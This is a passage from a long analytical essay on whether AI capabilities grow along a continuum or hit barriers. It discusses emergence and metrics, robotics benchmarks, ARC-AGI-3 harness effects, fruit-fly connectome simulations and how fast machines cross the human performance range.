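| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 0.001% |
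| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 60% |

If a researcher tested each model on 100 such tasks, the first two would probably fail every time, and the third would seem to have gained a new ability.

Wei replied that, for many tasks, people want exactly the right result. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. If a customer needs all 50 steps done, the jump from 0.5% to 60% is real and could change what the system is worth. Schaeffer's finding still helps forecasters, because it suggests that they can sometimes predict such jumps by measuring accuracy per step.

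METR's time horizon avoids part of this dispute because it counts only whole tasks but includes tasks of different lengths. Under the same assumptions, a model that is 90% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy, that length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, to about 693. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times as long, so steady improvement per step appears as steady growth rather than a sudden leap.

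Scoring doesn't explain every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by their error in predicting text. On some tasks, models performed at chance until this error fell below a certain level, and then their performance began to improve. The pattern remained when the researchers used continuous scores, such as the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Angelica Chen and colleagues reported the same year that a language model's prediction error, also a continuous measure, dropped abruptly during training, at about the time the model developed an internal way of tracking grammar.

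Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation between the two positions. They trained many small networks that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, networks of the same size mostly either succeeded or failed, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. Someone who trained only one network of each size, as companies usually do with their largest models, could see a sudden jump even though the odds of success had risen gradually.

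Genewein and colleagues say only that at least some apparent jumps may come from the choice of metric, which seems about right. Neither side's evidence gives the barrier view much support, because a jump that growth alone produces isn't a barrier. Better evidence for a barrier would be an ability on which models score near zero at every size anyone can afford to train, even with partial credit, and which then appears after a change of design.

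### The case against any single scale

Some critics object to the idea of a continuum itself, not just the choice of metric. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that it is a fallacy to treat narrow and general intelligence as two ends of a continuum. People described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and GPT-3 as first steps towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle to general AI was always common sense.

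The argument shows that success at one task is weak evidence of general progress, but not which first steps lead to further progress. Deep Blue's methods had little use outside games, but GPT-3's successors went on to write programs, answer questions about pictures and solve difficult mathematical problems. An index of nearly 40 benchmarks also partly answers the objection, because a model can't score high on it with a single skill. Mitchell would probably reply that models can do well on many benchmarks by learning shortcuts. A test called "reading comprehension" measures only a limited version of what the name suggests.

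Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on an argument by the philosopher Susan Schneider. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Any overall score has to weight the many possible goals and environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to do this. One reasonable formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and another equally reasonable one might give it a very different score. Legg and Hutter tried to find neutral weights, but their formula depends on the programming language, which suggests how hard that is.

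They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than people at some things, worse at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. So if an image classifier labels a strawberry as a poodle, that doesn't prove the system is far below human level, any more than optical illusions prove that people are stupid. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people. They also think AI may never pass through a stage at which its abilities look like a typical person's, so anyone waiting for that stage before worrying about superintelligence could be caught off guard.

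The strength of this argument depends on how closely abilities are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Among language models the correlations are strong, so the index is a reasonable summary of their abilities. The choice of weights also matters less when one system is better than another at nearly everything. For example, almost any weights will put GPT-5 above GPT-2. The choice becomes important when each side has strengths that the other lacks, as with a honeybee and a toddler, or a language model and a person. Judging how close AI is to human level requires this kind of comparison.

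One response is to score abilities separately, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues do in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper defines AGI as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper warns that a system without this ability could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired.

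Weighting every ability equally is as arbitrary as any other choice, so the ten separate scores are more informative than the total. The list may also omit abilities that nearly everyone has, such as finding one's way around a cluttered kitchen, because psychologists developed the underlying theory by studying how people's test scores differ. According to Moravec's argument, these abilities are the hardest for machines.

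Separate scores are better than a single index for finding barriers, because a barrier would show up as an ability that stays at zero while the others improve. Two zeros for memory are only weak evidence of a barrier. A strict pass mark can hide gradual improvement in memory as easily as in arithmetic, and engineers may be able to supply the missing ability by attaching a searchable store of notes to the model.

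## The order in which machines have gained abilities

Today's machines have a mix of abilities unlike that of any animal. Language models write mathematical proofs, an ability at the top of the scale from fly to human, but robots still struggle to cross a cluttered room and pick up objects, which a squirrel does routinely. People draw opposite conclusions from this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox. Some think machines have skipped the abilities lower on the scale and can do without them. Others think those abilities are the hardest to build and that machines will eventually need them.

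Abilities can appear in a fixed order for two reasons. A later one may depend on an earlier one, the way long division depends on subtraction, or it may come later only because nothing favoured it sooner. Machines that write proofs but can't tidy a kitchen show that writing proofs doesn't depend on being able to tidy. However, these machines learned from text by people who could do both. They may have acquired the writers' grasp of objects, causes and plans from that text, and a machine that had to invent mathematics for itself might need the earlier abilities.

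### Robots at the end of 2026

Videos are poor evidence of what robots can do because they may show the one success in 100 attempts, as Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* warns. Public races are better evidence. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, faster than any person has. A year earlier, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds. Yet Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says in the same article that picking up a Coke can is still very difficult. The can may be wet, half full or behind a mug, so a robot must handle more variation than it does on a running track.

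Robots do much worse when the task is new. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares twelve control systems for humanoid robots that move around and handle objects. XR-1, which did best on new tasks, succeeded in 25.2% of trials on them, compared with 80.2% on tasks from its training. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that no general-purpose robot system exceeded 30% on any of the paper's tests of everyday understanding.

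None of those systems succeeded at all on object permanence, which means knowing that a thing still exists once it is out of sight. They can't use earlier images from their cameras. More training wouldn't help such a system find a ball that it has no record of seeing, so this is a barrier in the sense defined above. It may be easy to overcome, because engineers already have ways to give machines a memory.

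Robots have also improved with more training data. Figure, a Californian company, says its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never entered, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds. A comparable model that hadn't first trained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so the extra data seem to explain the gain, as the continuum view would predict. But Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the company's figures had not been independently peer reviewed.

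In the most directly relevant result, general AI models commanded robot arms without being trained for the tasks (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and Chen, 2026, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*). They succeeded 85.6% of the time on a set of tests called RoboLab-120, against 49.2% and 42.9% for two leading kinds of specialist robot system. With real robots, they succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks. *Humanoid robots are coming* (Hindustan Times) reports that OpenAI's latest language model, GPT-6 Astra, can similarly teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm, although OpenAI didn't design it for the physical world.

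These models became good at language and reasoning first and then applied that knowledge to physical tasks, the reverse of the order in evolution. That counts against the idea that machines must start with an animal's skills and build on them. It doesn't show that they have those skills, because a squirrel's leap needs balance and split-second corrections that most work with a robot arm does not. Hindustan Times also notes that doing a job once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. At a success rate of 104 in 108, a robot would complete 20 such tasks in a row less than half the time, if its failures were independent.

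### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) after listening to Sutton's interview with Patel. Evolution shaped animal brains, while language models get their abilities by imitating what people have put on the internet, so Karpathy calls the models ghosts. In a later interview that Willison (2025) quotes, he says the models start from a different point in the space of possible minds than animals do. He thinks developers can and should make them more animal-like over time.

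Sutton accepts much the same facts and concludes that language models are the wrong foundation. He wants systems that learn by acting in the world, explore out of curiosity and never stop learning, according to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025). Karpathy accepts part of the criticism. People choose a model's training text, the answers it imitates and what it gets rewarded for, so its abilities don't come from one simple method that improves with computation alone.

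In Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy's main reply to Sutton is that animals don't learn the way Sutton wants machines to either, because they depend on an outer loop of evolution. A foal stands within an hour or two of birth, so it has little time to learn how by trial and error. It inherits most of that ability, which natural selection shaped in its ancestors. Anyone building a machine with a squirrel's abilities would need a substitute for evolution, and training on human text may be a practical one.

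Karpathy seems right about newborn animals, but this answers only part of Sutton's complaint, which is largely about what a system learns once it is at work. A squirrel, for example, cannot inherit knowledge of where it buried this autumn's nuts. Karpathy also suggests, in a line Hua quotes in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier argument from flight.

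If machines don't have to gain abilities in the order animals did, continuum theorists can still hold that growth is enough, but they can't use a ranking like Moravec's to predict which ability comes next. They have to rely on trends among machines instead. People who believe in several barriers also can't assume that engineers will need as many inventions as there were transitions between flies and humans, since machines may already have made some of the later transitions and missed some of the earlier ones.

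Sutton and LeCun have the most to prove, because they must show that human-level AI needs the abilities animals have. A machine could do nearly all cognitive work and still be bad at housework. Their case is stronger for abilities that both office work and foraging require, such as learning from recent events and planning in an unfamiliar place.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests to expose what AI still lacks, released ARC-AGI-3 to test these abilities. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model scored 0.5% at release. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

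The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and this one gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. It scored 96.7% there even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so how a system stores and reuses its earlier work can matter more than how long it reasons.

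People who ignored the difference between the harnesses exaggerated how fast AI had improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%.

Astra also needed little experience of each game. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among the players who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines learned to solve the games.

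In another set-up, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find a route, then added programs for combat and for guards on patrol, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game. This looks like a counterexample to Sutton's claim that no AI system had learned a model and then planned with it. He could reply that Astra stored what it learned in programs and notes, and its network didn't change.

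Such a large rise within six months might suggest that AI has overcome a barrier, but growth alone could also explain it. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change". It also observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Suppose a game has five rules and a model must discover all of them to solve it. If its chance of discovering each rule rises from 35% to 91%, its chance of solving the game rises from 0.5% to 62%.

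The scores in between fit this explanation. Sol scored 7.8%, and *Claude Opus 5*, the foundation's July results page, reports 30.2% for the Anthropic model of that name. But companies would also produce scores in between if they found a new design and then refined it. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to train an older design with as much computation and data as Astra had and see whether it still scored near zero. Few organisations could afford that, and they have little commercial reason to try. If there was a barrier, machines got past it soon after the test appeared.

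ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, so they leave out much of what makes the world hard for a squirrel or an employee.

The leap on ARC-AGI-3 came while general progress, as measured by Epoch AI's index, was close to its usual pace. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

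AI models' time horizons have grown beyond what METR's current tests can reliably measure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates, including one from Anthropic, put the doubling time at about four months. By May, the estimated horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed.

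### Learning quickly, and learning on the job

Critics still say machines lack two abilities that animals have: learning from few examples and learning after deployment. ARC-AGI-3 is the best recent evidence that machines can learn from few examples. But Astra had been trained on an enormous amount of text before it played the games, so the result shows only that it needs few examples after that training. People also bring years of experience and a long evolutionary history to the games, and there is no agreed way to compare the two kinds of preparation.

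Machines have a worse record with physical tasks. Figure's robots could fold towels in a stranger's home only because they had trained on folding towels elsewhere. Understanding AI reports that nobody knows how to give robots a worker's ability to switch between many tasks and learn new ones on the job. The robot maker 1X seems to agree for now, since buyers of its home robot, NEO, will be able to book a remote human expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores.

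A store of memories can let a system do some learning after deployment, even if its network's weights never change. Bagherieh and colleagues gave their system a memory that it carried from one attempt to the next, and its failure rate on a set of two-armed robot tasks fell by a factor of 4.6.

Sutton wouldn't count this as learning, and notes may well have limits. A note can record that a drawer sticks, but it is less clear that notes can give a system the kind of skill people acquire through months of practice. The work with games and robot arms didn't test that. But inside a computer, machines now show enough of both abilities that it is hard to call either one a barrier that growth and a good memory system can't overcome.

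### Flies in a computer

Copying a fly's brain would be a more literal way to start at the bottom of the scale. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation built from a map of the fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits. The model has only one adjustable number, the effect of a single synapse.

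The researchers used the simulation to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. They then used light to activate the same types in living flies. Ten of the 11 types predicted to work did, as did four of the 95 predicted not to. The predictions were therefore correct for 101 types, or 95%. But predicting that no type would work would have been correct 87% of the time, so a more informative result is that the simulation identified ten of the 14 types that worked, with one false alarm.

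Simulated sugar activated the motor neuron for feeding in every simulation with the measured connection strengths, but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths. The model therefore captures some short routes from sensation to movement.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean off dust and then eats. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest result, in which the brain model controlled the body through a small number of neurons that steered it, sped it up and slowed it down. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produced the walking movements. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the simulated vision had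 little effect on behaviour.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video can't show whether the brain model was doing anything more than that.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by giving a simulated fly the wiring of a worm. They fed signals from the fly's body into a model of the worm's 302 neurons and trained an artificial network to convert the output into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. They argue that random wiring could have worked as well, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

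The same doubt applies to the flies that played video games in September. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a version of *Doom* in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons, software turns the brain's activity into game controls, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine neurons. No neuron in a fly means "shoot", so a person or a training program has to assign that meaning. The programmer told reporters that his fly had killed an enemy but that he didn't think it had learned to. Another developer's fly parked a car after hundreds of failed attempts, according to Business Standard. If someone keeps adjusting the links until the car is parked, the adjustments may have solved the problem, and a random network might have worked equally well. These games are not evidence that a fly's brain can support anything beyond a fly's cognition.

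The difficulty remains even when nothing is trained. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) connected a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord to a simulated body through fixed rules. Their fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% when they rewired the connections and 2% when they replayed its leg commands with the senses off. These seem to be the right controls, and they suggest that the wiring guided the fly to the food.

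Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and came to a different conclusion. One of the fixed rules turns the fly towards the source by slowing the legs on the side where the odour is stronger. The brain supplies this rule with only one number, for how attractive the odour is. With the rule switched off, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the number fixed at +1, the fly reached 23.5 sources with the intact brain and 22.9 with a shuffled one. This shows that the rule did the navigating and that shuffling had only spoiled the number. The rebuild doesn't fully settle the question, because it reached only 71% of the sources with the intact brain and missed the standard of accuracy that Muñoz Arias had set in advance, but the result with the fixed number is hard to explain another way.

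For a valid test, researchers would therefore have to base the links between brain and body on what biologists know about real neurons, and fix them before seeing how the fly performs. They should then replace the brain with shuffled wiring, a simple script and a constant signal in turn, and check that performance collapses each time. The shuffling needs care because it can create shortcuts from the senses to the muscles that a real fly doesn't have. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) examines this problem, starting from an experiment in which randomised wiring evolved to outperform a simplified fly connectome.

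The comparison also requires enough shuffled networks. With only five, if wiring makes no difference, the real brain is equally likely to take any of six ranks, so it will come first or last a third of the time. The most demanding test would be to teach a living fly something unusual, map its brain and see whether the simulation behaves as if it had learned the same thing.

Muñoz Arias also looked for abilities that depend on the wiring. In his simulations, sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend, and a leg resisted being pushed. The leg reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. But the simulated flies could not walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without added controllers. This may be partly because a wiring map leaves out the true strength of each synapse, most of the electrical connections between neurons, and the chemicals that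 change how whole circuits behave.

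## How long machines take to cross the human range

The human range is the span from weak to best human performance on a task. Forecasters need to know how far an ordinary person is from a genius, as well as how far machines are from an ordinary person. If the range is short, machines may go from nearly useless to better than everyone within months, but if it is long, people could spend decades working alongside machines of middling ability.

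### Two diagrams

The best-known picture of a short human range comes from a 2008 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences). He contrasts two diagrams, each a line on which intelligence increases to the right. In the diagram he attributes to other people, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein are widely and evenly spaced. In his own, all four are close together near the left end, with the village idiot right next to Einstein, and the line continues far beyond them. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this version in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged way off to the right.

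Readers have taken two claims from the diagram. One is that a mind could surpass Einstein by far more than Einstein surpassed anyone else. The other is that a machine that matches a weak human will soon match the best. Either could be true without the other. Machines could take fifty years to get from the village idiot to Einstein and still have enormous room to improve, or they could cross the human range in a week and stop improving just beyond it.

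Yudkowsky's essay argues mainly that minds better than ours are possible. He points out that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, not for physics, and that they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers. This is good evidence for his claim, but it has little bearing on how fast engineers will get machines from one person's level to another's.

### Similar brains

The argument for a fast crossing is that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. An engineer who could build the village idiot should therefore need only small adjustments to build Einstein. Scott Alexander's 2017 essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex) gives the example of an AI that reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, and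 might then reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts rejects the argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She suggests that the smartest people may be better copies of the same design as everyone else, rather than having a better design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can barely move. A car that is slow because its fuel tank is broken needs only an afternoon's repair, since it already contains nearly all the engineering of a fast car. But someone who has just built their first car, which goes two miles an hour, may need two centuries of engineering to make a fast one.

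AI Impacts says harmful mutations could cause some of the variation between people, but doesn't claim to know how much. Suppose each child has U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces a person's expected number of children by a fraction s. If people carry n such mutations on average, natural selection removes about sn per generation, so the number settles where sn = U, or n = U/s. With U at 1 and s at 1%, people carry 100 on average, and chance alone leaves most of them with between 80 and 120. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence. The calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so we could see both dull and brilliant people whether that is easy or nearly impossible.

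This undermines the argument that machines will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. The argument might still hold for a machine that resembled the broken rocket car. If a company had a complete design for human-level intelligence, held back by a few bugs or too little computing power, fixing those problems could quickly make the machine much more capable. Byrnes expects something like this once researchers discover the core of intelligence that he thinks they are missing.

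### Why the range might look wide

When Alexander wrote, he had seen AI Impacts' evidence that machines had taken decades to cross the human range in several games, and he found this hard to reconcile with the similarity of human brains. He thought mutations could explain why people differ, but not why those differences look so large compared with the gap between a mouse and a person.

Alexander considered whether people play chess with mental hardware built for something else. He imagined a girl whose expensive gaming computer runs only *Minecraft*, so she builds a slow calculator out of the game's blocks. A weak chess player may be using a powerful brain in a similarly indirect way, while a master has learned to use more of its power directly. The human range in chess would then be wide because its bottom is so low. But driving relies on recognising objects and moving among them, which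 brains evolved to do, so this explanation suggests that its human range should be narrower. In 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. They have since improved, and according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025, though generally in favourable weather and with people available to take over remotely. If Alexander was right about 2017, that improvement took years, so driving remains a problem for his explanation.

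Another possibility is that machines spend little time at human level in any single skill. A self-driving car may have superhuman reflexes but drive worse than a learner on ice, and its overall performance may fall between the two. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. A selection effect, like the one Narayanan proposed for Moravec's paradox, could be part of the reason. People tend to hold contests between humans and machines in tasks where either could win, and not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

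Alexander favored the explanation that humans are so far above other animals that even a small fraction of the gap is large. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, mutations could put someone far below Einstein and still leave them well above a chimpanzee. A machine that started at zero and gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years. It would take another 45 years to match Einstein, and 37.5 of those would come after it had matched the village idiot.

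The numbers on this scale are invented, so they show only that the explanation is coherent. Alexander looked for support in brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. The spread among the men is 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the 550 between the smallest human brain in the sample and the largest chimpanzee brain. But brain volume is a poor guide to ability, as the tests on ravens and jackdaws showed.

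Alexander's explanation also worried him, because if evolution got from chimpanzees to Einstein in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. Crossing the human range could then take little engineering, even if performance varies widely within it. This inference depends on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, and Christiano's argument about what evolution was selecting for weakens that comparison.

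### The record in games and tests

In AI Impacts' early estimates, chess programs took about 40 years to rise from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in their games. The group's later figures are longer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years, from 1957, when a program played at about 800, the level of a human beginner, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated person, had 2851. The 1957 rating is uncertain because it comes from a graph by Moravec that apparently gives no source.

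For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, gives more than 30 years, ending with the program AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked player in 2017. Summaries from AI Impacts (2020) add English draughts and the video game *StarCraft*. The table combines these results with faster and more recent cases:

| Task | Weak human level | Strong human level | Years to cross |
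|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Highest-rated player (2006) | 49 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Better than any person | Over 30 |
| *StarCraft* | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, 19% errors (2012) | Trained person, 5.1% errors (2015) | 3 |
| Competition mathematics | Computer science PhD student, 40% correct (2022) | Three-time olympiad gold medallist, 90% correct (2024) | About 2 |
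| Competitive programming | Typical contestant (2022) | Best university team (2025) | About 3½ |

The figures for photographs come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). It sets the untrained human level at the median of only five people, and programs took more than 14 years to reach that level.

The mathematics row uses MATH, a collection of competition problems. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, lists the human scores, each of which comes from one person. Google's Minerva got about half the problems right in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 got about 95% of a sample of them right in 2024. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed like a typical contestant in online programming competitions. Three and a half years later, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the programming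 world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved eleven.

These recent crossings fit a pattern that Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Where machines overtake experts, they have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching it in one or two years. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 in 2024, a silver medal, and 35 in 2025, a gold. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed days of computation. The 2025 system worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Margondai and colleagues give this case extra weight because the organisers certified the gold medal and the problems were new. Companies announced most of the other crossings themselves, and some models had probably seen test questions in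 training.

The recent crossings look faster partly because they cover less of the human range. A beginner at chess has barely learned the rules, but a typical contestant in a programming competition already programs well, and an olympiad contestant is among the best young mathematicians in a country. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that developers test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs surpassed less skilled people. The money and computing power going into AI have also grown enormously, so a year of work in 2025 could achieve much more than a year in 1965.

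A slow crossing can include a sudden leap. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game, and by the following March AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks, so the older programs may have been near a barrier inside the human range. Alternatively, they may have needed only more computing power, since they had been improving fairly steadily.

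### Putting people on the models' scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to measure the human range across many skills by adding groups of people to the data behind Epoch AI's index, as if each group were a model. On technical and scientific tests, average people had an ability of 0.55, skilled people from other fields 1.54, experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53, which puts experts exactly halfway between average people and top performers. By the Lab's trend line, the best models passed average people in December 2022 and experts in May 2025, and will pass top performers in about October 2027. The whole crossing would then take nearly five years.

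The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. The Lab had left out eight benchmarks that people find easy and models used to find hard. When it put them back, average people ranked above experts, because researchers had mostly tested average people on the easy benchmarks and experts on the hard ones.

A follow-up from the Lab, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), estimates four abilities separately and assumes that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at each. By late August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were roughly level with skilled non-specialists at long computer tasks and still below experts at abstract puzzles. These estimates are from just before GPT-6 Astra's release. Four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently.

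The follow-up also shows that the crossing date can depend on the scale used. On the single scale, models passed experts in 2025, but on the separate scale for science, every model since 2023 scores above them. The Lab thinks this is because the science tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. A machine can leave the human range in one ability while still halfway across it in another, so there may be no single crossing time for general intelligence.

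### Yudkowsky's revision

In 2025 someone wrote on X that the diagram had been completely wrong to show only a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he added that crossing it had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024, and that he had won a bet on the subject. This was probably his bet with Christiano about how soon an AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad.

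Seven per cent of the years can be a much larger share of the engineering work, because the amount of work done each year keeps growing. If the work going into AI had doubled every five years, the latest five years would contain about half of all the work ever done. Measured by work, the human range would then be about as wide as everything below it.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much, because they took the diagram to be about how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's, which recent progress hasn't tested. He replied that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, and that he hadn't been discussing what lies beyond Einstein. Others remembered him and his colleagues expecting AI to go from almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. By that standard, even five years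 is slow. Still others thought it was too early to judge, since no model had clearly reached Einstein's level and the curve would still be steep if that took a few more years.

Defenders of the original claim also argue that language models are a special case. Training on text takes a network from random settings to roughly ordinary human ability in a single run lasting months, because the internet is full of writing by ordinary people. Far less text shows how a genius thinks, so further gains need new ideas from researchers and come slowly. If so, the crossing is slow because language models learn by imitation, and an AI that learned in another way might cross the human range without slowing down.

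The main objection is that measured progress shows no such slowdown. Time horizons have grown at least as fast since GPT-4 as before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. The two sides are partly comparing different things, since those who see a slowdown compare the start and end of a single training run, while those who object compare successive models. Successive models could improve steadily even if each improvement needed a new idea. But anyone who says progress slowed after ordinary human level needs a measure that shows the slowdown, and the usual measures don't.

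The argument about imitation may still hold for some kinds of work. The measures that show faster progress are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and a model can learn from its own attempts instead of copying people. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If progress on those tasks slows near the level of a competent professional while models keep improving at mathematics, a likely reason would be the lack of expert examples to copy.

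## What each view implies for when human-level AI arrives

Whether the path to human-level AI is a continuum or has barriers doesn't determine how long it will take. Progress along a continuum could take a century, and the last barrier could fall next year. But the two views require different estimates. A continuum theorist can get a date by dividing the remaining distance by the speed of progress, while a barrier theorist has to estimate how likely a discovery is in any given year. Two toy models, whose numbers are illustrative rather than predictive, show how much this difference matters.

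### Dividing a distance by a speed

Suppose engineers have just built a machine with a fly's cognition, and that reaching human cognition takes growth equal to the gap between the two nervous systems, 5.7 orders of magnitude. Suppose also that training computation grows fivefold a year, roughly its average rate from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-4 in 2023, when it rose by 7.6 orders of magnitude.

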